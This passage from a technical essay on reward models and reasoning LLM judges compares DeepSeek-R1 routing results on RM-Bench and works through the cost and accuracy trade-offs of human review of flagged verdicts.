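*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and found that reasoning raised accuracy by about 10 points while less than doubling computation. Alternatives such as adding worked examples to the prompt gained less and increased computation more than eightfold. In *IF-RewardBench*, turning off reasoning for GLM-4.6 lowered the rank correlation with the correct order from 0.42 to 0.28 when it judged individual constraints, but only from 0.27 to 0.25 when it judged whole responses.

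How developers set up the judge may matter as much as how long it reasons. Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, an early 2025 reasoning model, on 300 comparisons from RewardBench. It was right on 95.6% of reasoning problems but only 73.3% of safety problems. Xu, Lu and colleagues tested the same model on the full benchmark in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) and got 91.1% on safety. The small sample may explain some of the difference, and different instructions could explain the rest.

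Xu and colleagues' main experiment resembles Li and colleagues' workflow. A fast reward model with 8 billion parameters compares two responses and estimates its uncertainty from how far the pair is from its training data. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, DeepSeek-R1 judges the pair instead. The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench at successively lower thresholds. The last column shows the average accuracy when the same number of pairs, chosen at random, went to DeepSeek-R1.

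| Pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Chat | Math | Code | Safety | Average | Average, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1 | 59.5 | 54.2 | 91.2 | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| 2.0% | 68.7 | 60.0 | 54.7 | 91.4 | 68.7 | 68.5 |
| 10.7% | 69.6 | 64.9 | 59.7 | 92.0 | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| 26.7% | 71.3 | 73.8 | 68.7 | 92.6 | 76.6 | 73.5 |
| 44.1% | 73.2 | 83.5 | 78.3 | 92.7 | 81.9 | 77.1 |
| All | 76.8 | 95.7 | 87.8 | 92.0 | 88.1 | 88.1 |

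Sending every pair to DeepSeek-R1 added 36 points in math and 34 in code, but 10 in chat and less than one in safety. Sending the most uncertain 44% captured about 70% of the gain, while sending only the most uncertain 2% captured about 3%, hardly more than a random 2% would. This reward model's errors were spread over a large share of the pairs, whereas in Li and colleagues' workflow a few hard cases accounted for most of the difficulty.

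DeepSeek-R1 is also a far larger model than the fast model, so its advantage does not come from reasoning alone. Xu and colleagues used the combined system in reinforcement learning. On a benchmark of difficult prompts, the trained policy won 29.8% of comparisons when 18% of pairs went to DeepSeek-R1, 28.5% when about as many pairs were sent at random, and 28.1% with the fast model alone. A language model judged these comparisons too.

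### When two judges agree

MCMC can start from the network's samples and correct them, because the likelihood determines where the chains end up. A reasoning judge has no comparable correction. Its criteria come from its own training, and no theorem guarantees that longer reasoning approaches what people would conclude after careful thought. If the reward model and the judge both learned from labels that favor agreeing with the user, the judge may reach the same wrong verdict with a longer argument.

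Agreement between the two can therefore mislead. Suppose the fast model is wrong on 20% of pairs and the slow one on 10%. If their errors are independent, they agree on 74% of pairs, and 2.7% of those shared verdicts are wrong. If instead the fast model is wrong on every pair that the slow one gets wrong, they agree on 90% of pairs, and 11% of the shared verdicts are wrong. A developer who saw agreement rise from 74% to 90% might conclude that the shared verdicts had become more reliable, even though they were about four times as likely to be wrong.

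Disagreement is more useful, since at least one of the two must be wrong, which gives developers a reason to ask people.

### Deferring to people

Semi-amortized inference starts from a network's estimate and refines it for a single case. The closest equivalent for a reward model is to collect new human labels on that case and use them to update the model's prediction. Suppose the model predicts that 80% of people will prefer the first of two responses, and developers give this prediction the weight of ten labels. If only 6 of 20 new labelers prefer that response, the revised estimate is (8 + 6)/(10 + 20), or 47%.

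Xu and colleagues suggest sending the most uncertain pairs to human annotators, but leave this to future work. Suppose a reward model judges 100,000 outputs and gets 1,000 of the verdicts wrong. A flag marks 2% of the outputs, and five people review each of those 2,000, which takes 10,000 labels. The result depends on how many of the 1,000 wrong verdicts are on flagged outputs.

| | Flag catches 70% of bad verdicts | Flag catches 10% |
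|---|---|---|
| Bad verdicts among the 2,000 reviewed | 700 | 100 |
| Labels per bad verdict caught | 14 | 100 |
| Bad verdicts left if reviewers are always right | 300 | 900 |
| Bad verdicts left if reviewers are right 90% of the time | 500 | 1,100 |

In the last row, review with the weaker flag increases the number of bad verdicts, because the reviewers correct 90 of the 100 bad verdicts but overturn 190 of the 1,900 good ones. Review helps only if the reviewers are more accurate than the reward model on the flagged outputs. With the better flag, the reward model is right on 65% of those outputs, so even fairly careless reviewers improve the result. With the weaker flag, it is right on 95%, so reviewers must be more than 95% accurate to help. False alarms therefore matter more here than in Li and colleagues' workflow, where the slower method rarely makes an answer worse.

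Reviewers also need enough time and information, since hurried ones will probably repeat the original labelers' mistakes. Producing 10,000 labels takes 14 hours at five seconds each, but almost 1,700 hours at ten minutes each, with search tools and a way to run code. Developers could reduce the total by using one or two careful reviewers per output instead of five hurried ones, at least for factual questions, where extra votes can't replace checking the answer.

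### What each outcome would favor

Developers could use the same reviews to find out where the errors come from. For each flagged response, they would collect quick labels under the original conditions and careful labels from people with more time and better tools.

If the quick labels contradict the reward model, it has failed to predict the judgments it was trained to predict. That makes it more likely that the error comes from sharing one network across all cases, especially if a version of the same model that reasons for longer comes closer to the quick labels. But if no set of scores can match the preference rates, as when labelers prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, the error comes from the Bradley-Terry formula.

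If the quick labels agree with the reward model and the careful ones contradict both, that supports the view that the labels are at fault. More computation would then help only if it led the judge to something the original labelers had missed. This may be what happened in math and code. RM-Bench compares verdicts with correct answers rather than with labelers' choices, so DeepSeek-R1's large gains there could mean either that the fast model learned its labels badly or that the labelers had not checked the mathematics. The benchmark results are not enough to tell which explanation is right, but collecting a few hundred quick labels on the same pairs could be.

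If optimization is to blame, as this view holds, errors of either kind should be rare among the starting model's responses and common among the trained policy's. A fixed amount of review would then soon be too little. If training raised the number of bad verdicts in the example from 1,000 to 10,000, reviewing 2,000 outputs could catch at most a fifth of them, even with a perfect flag.
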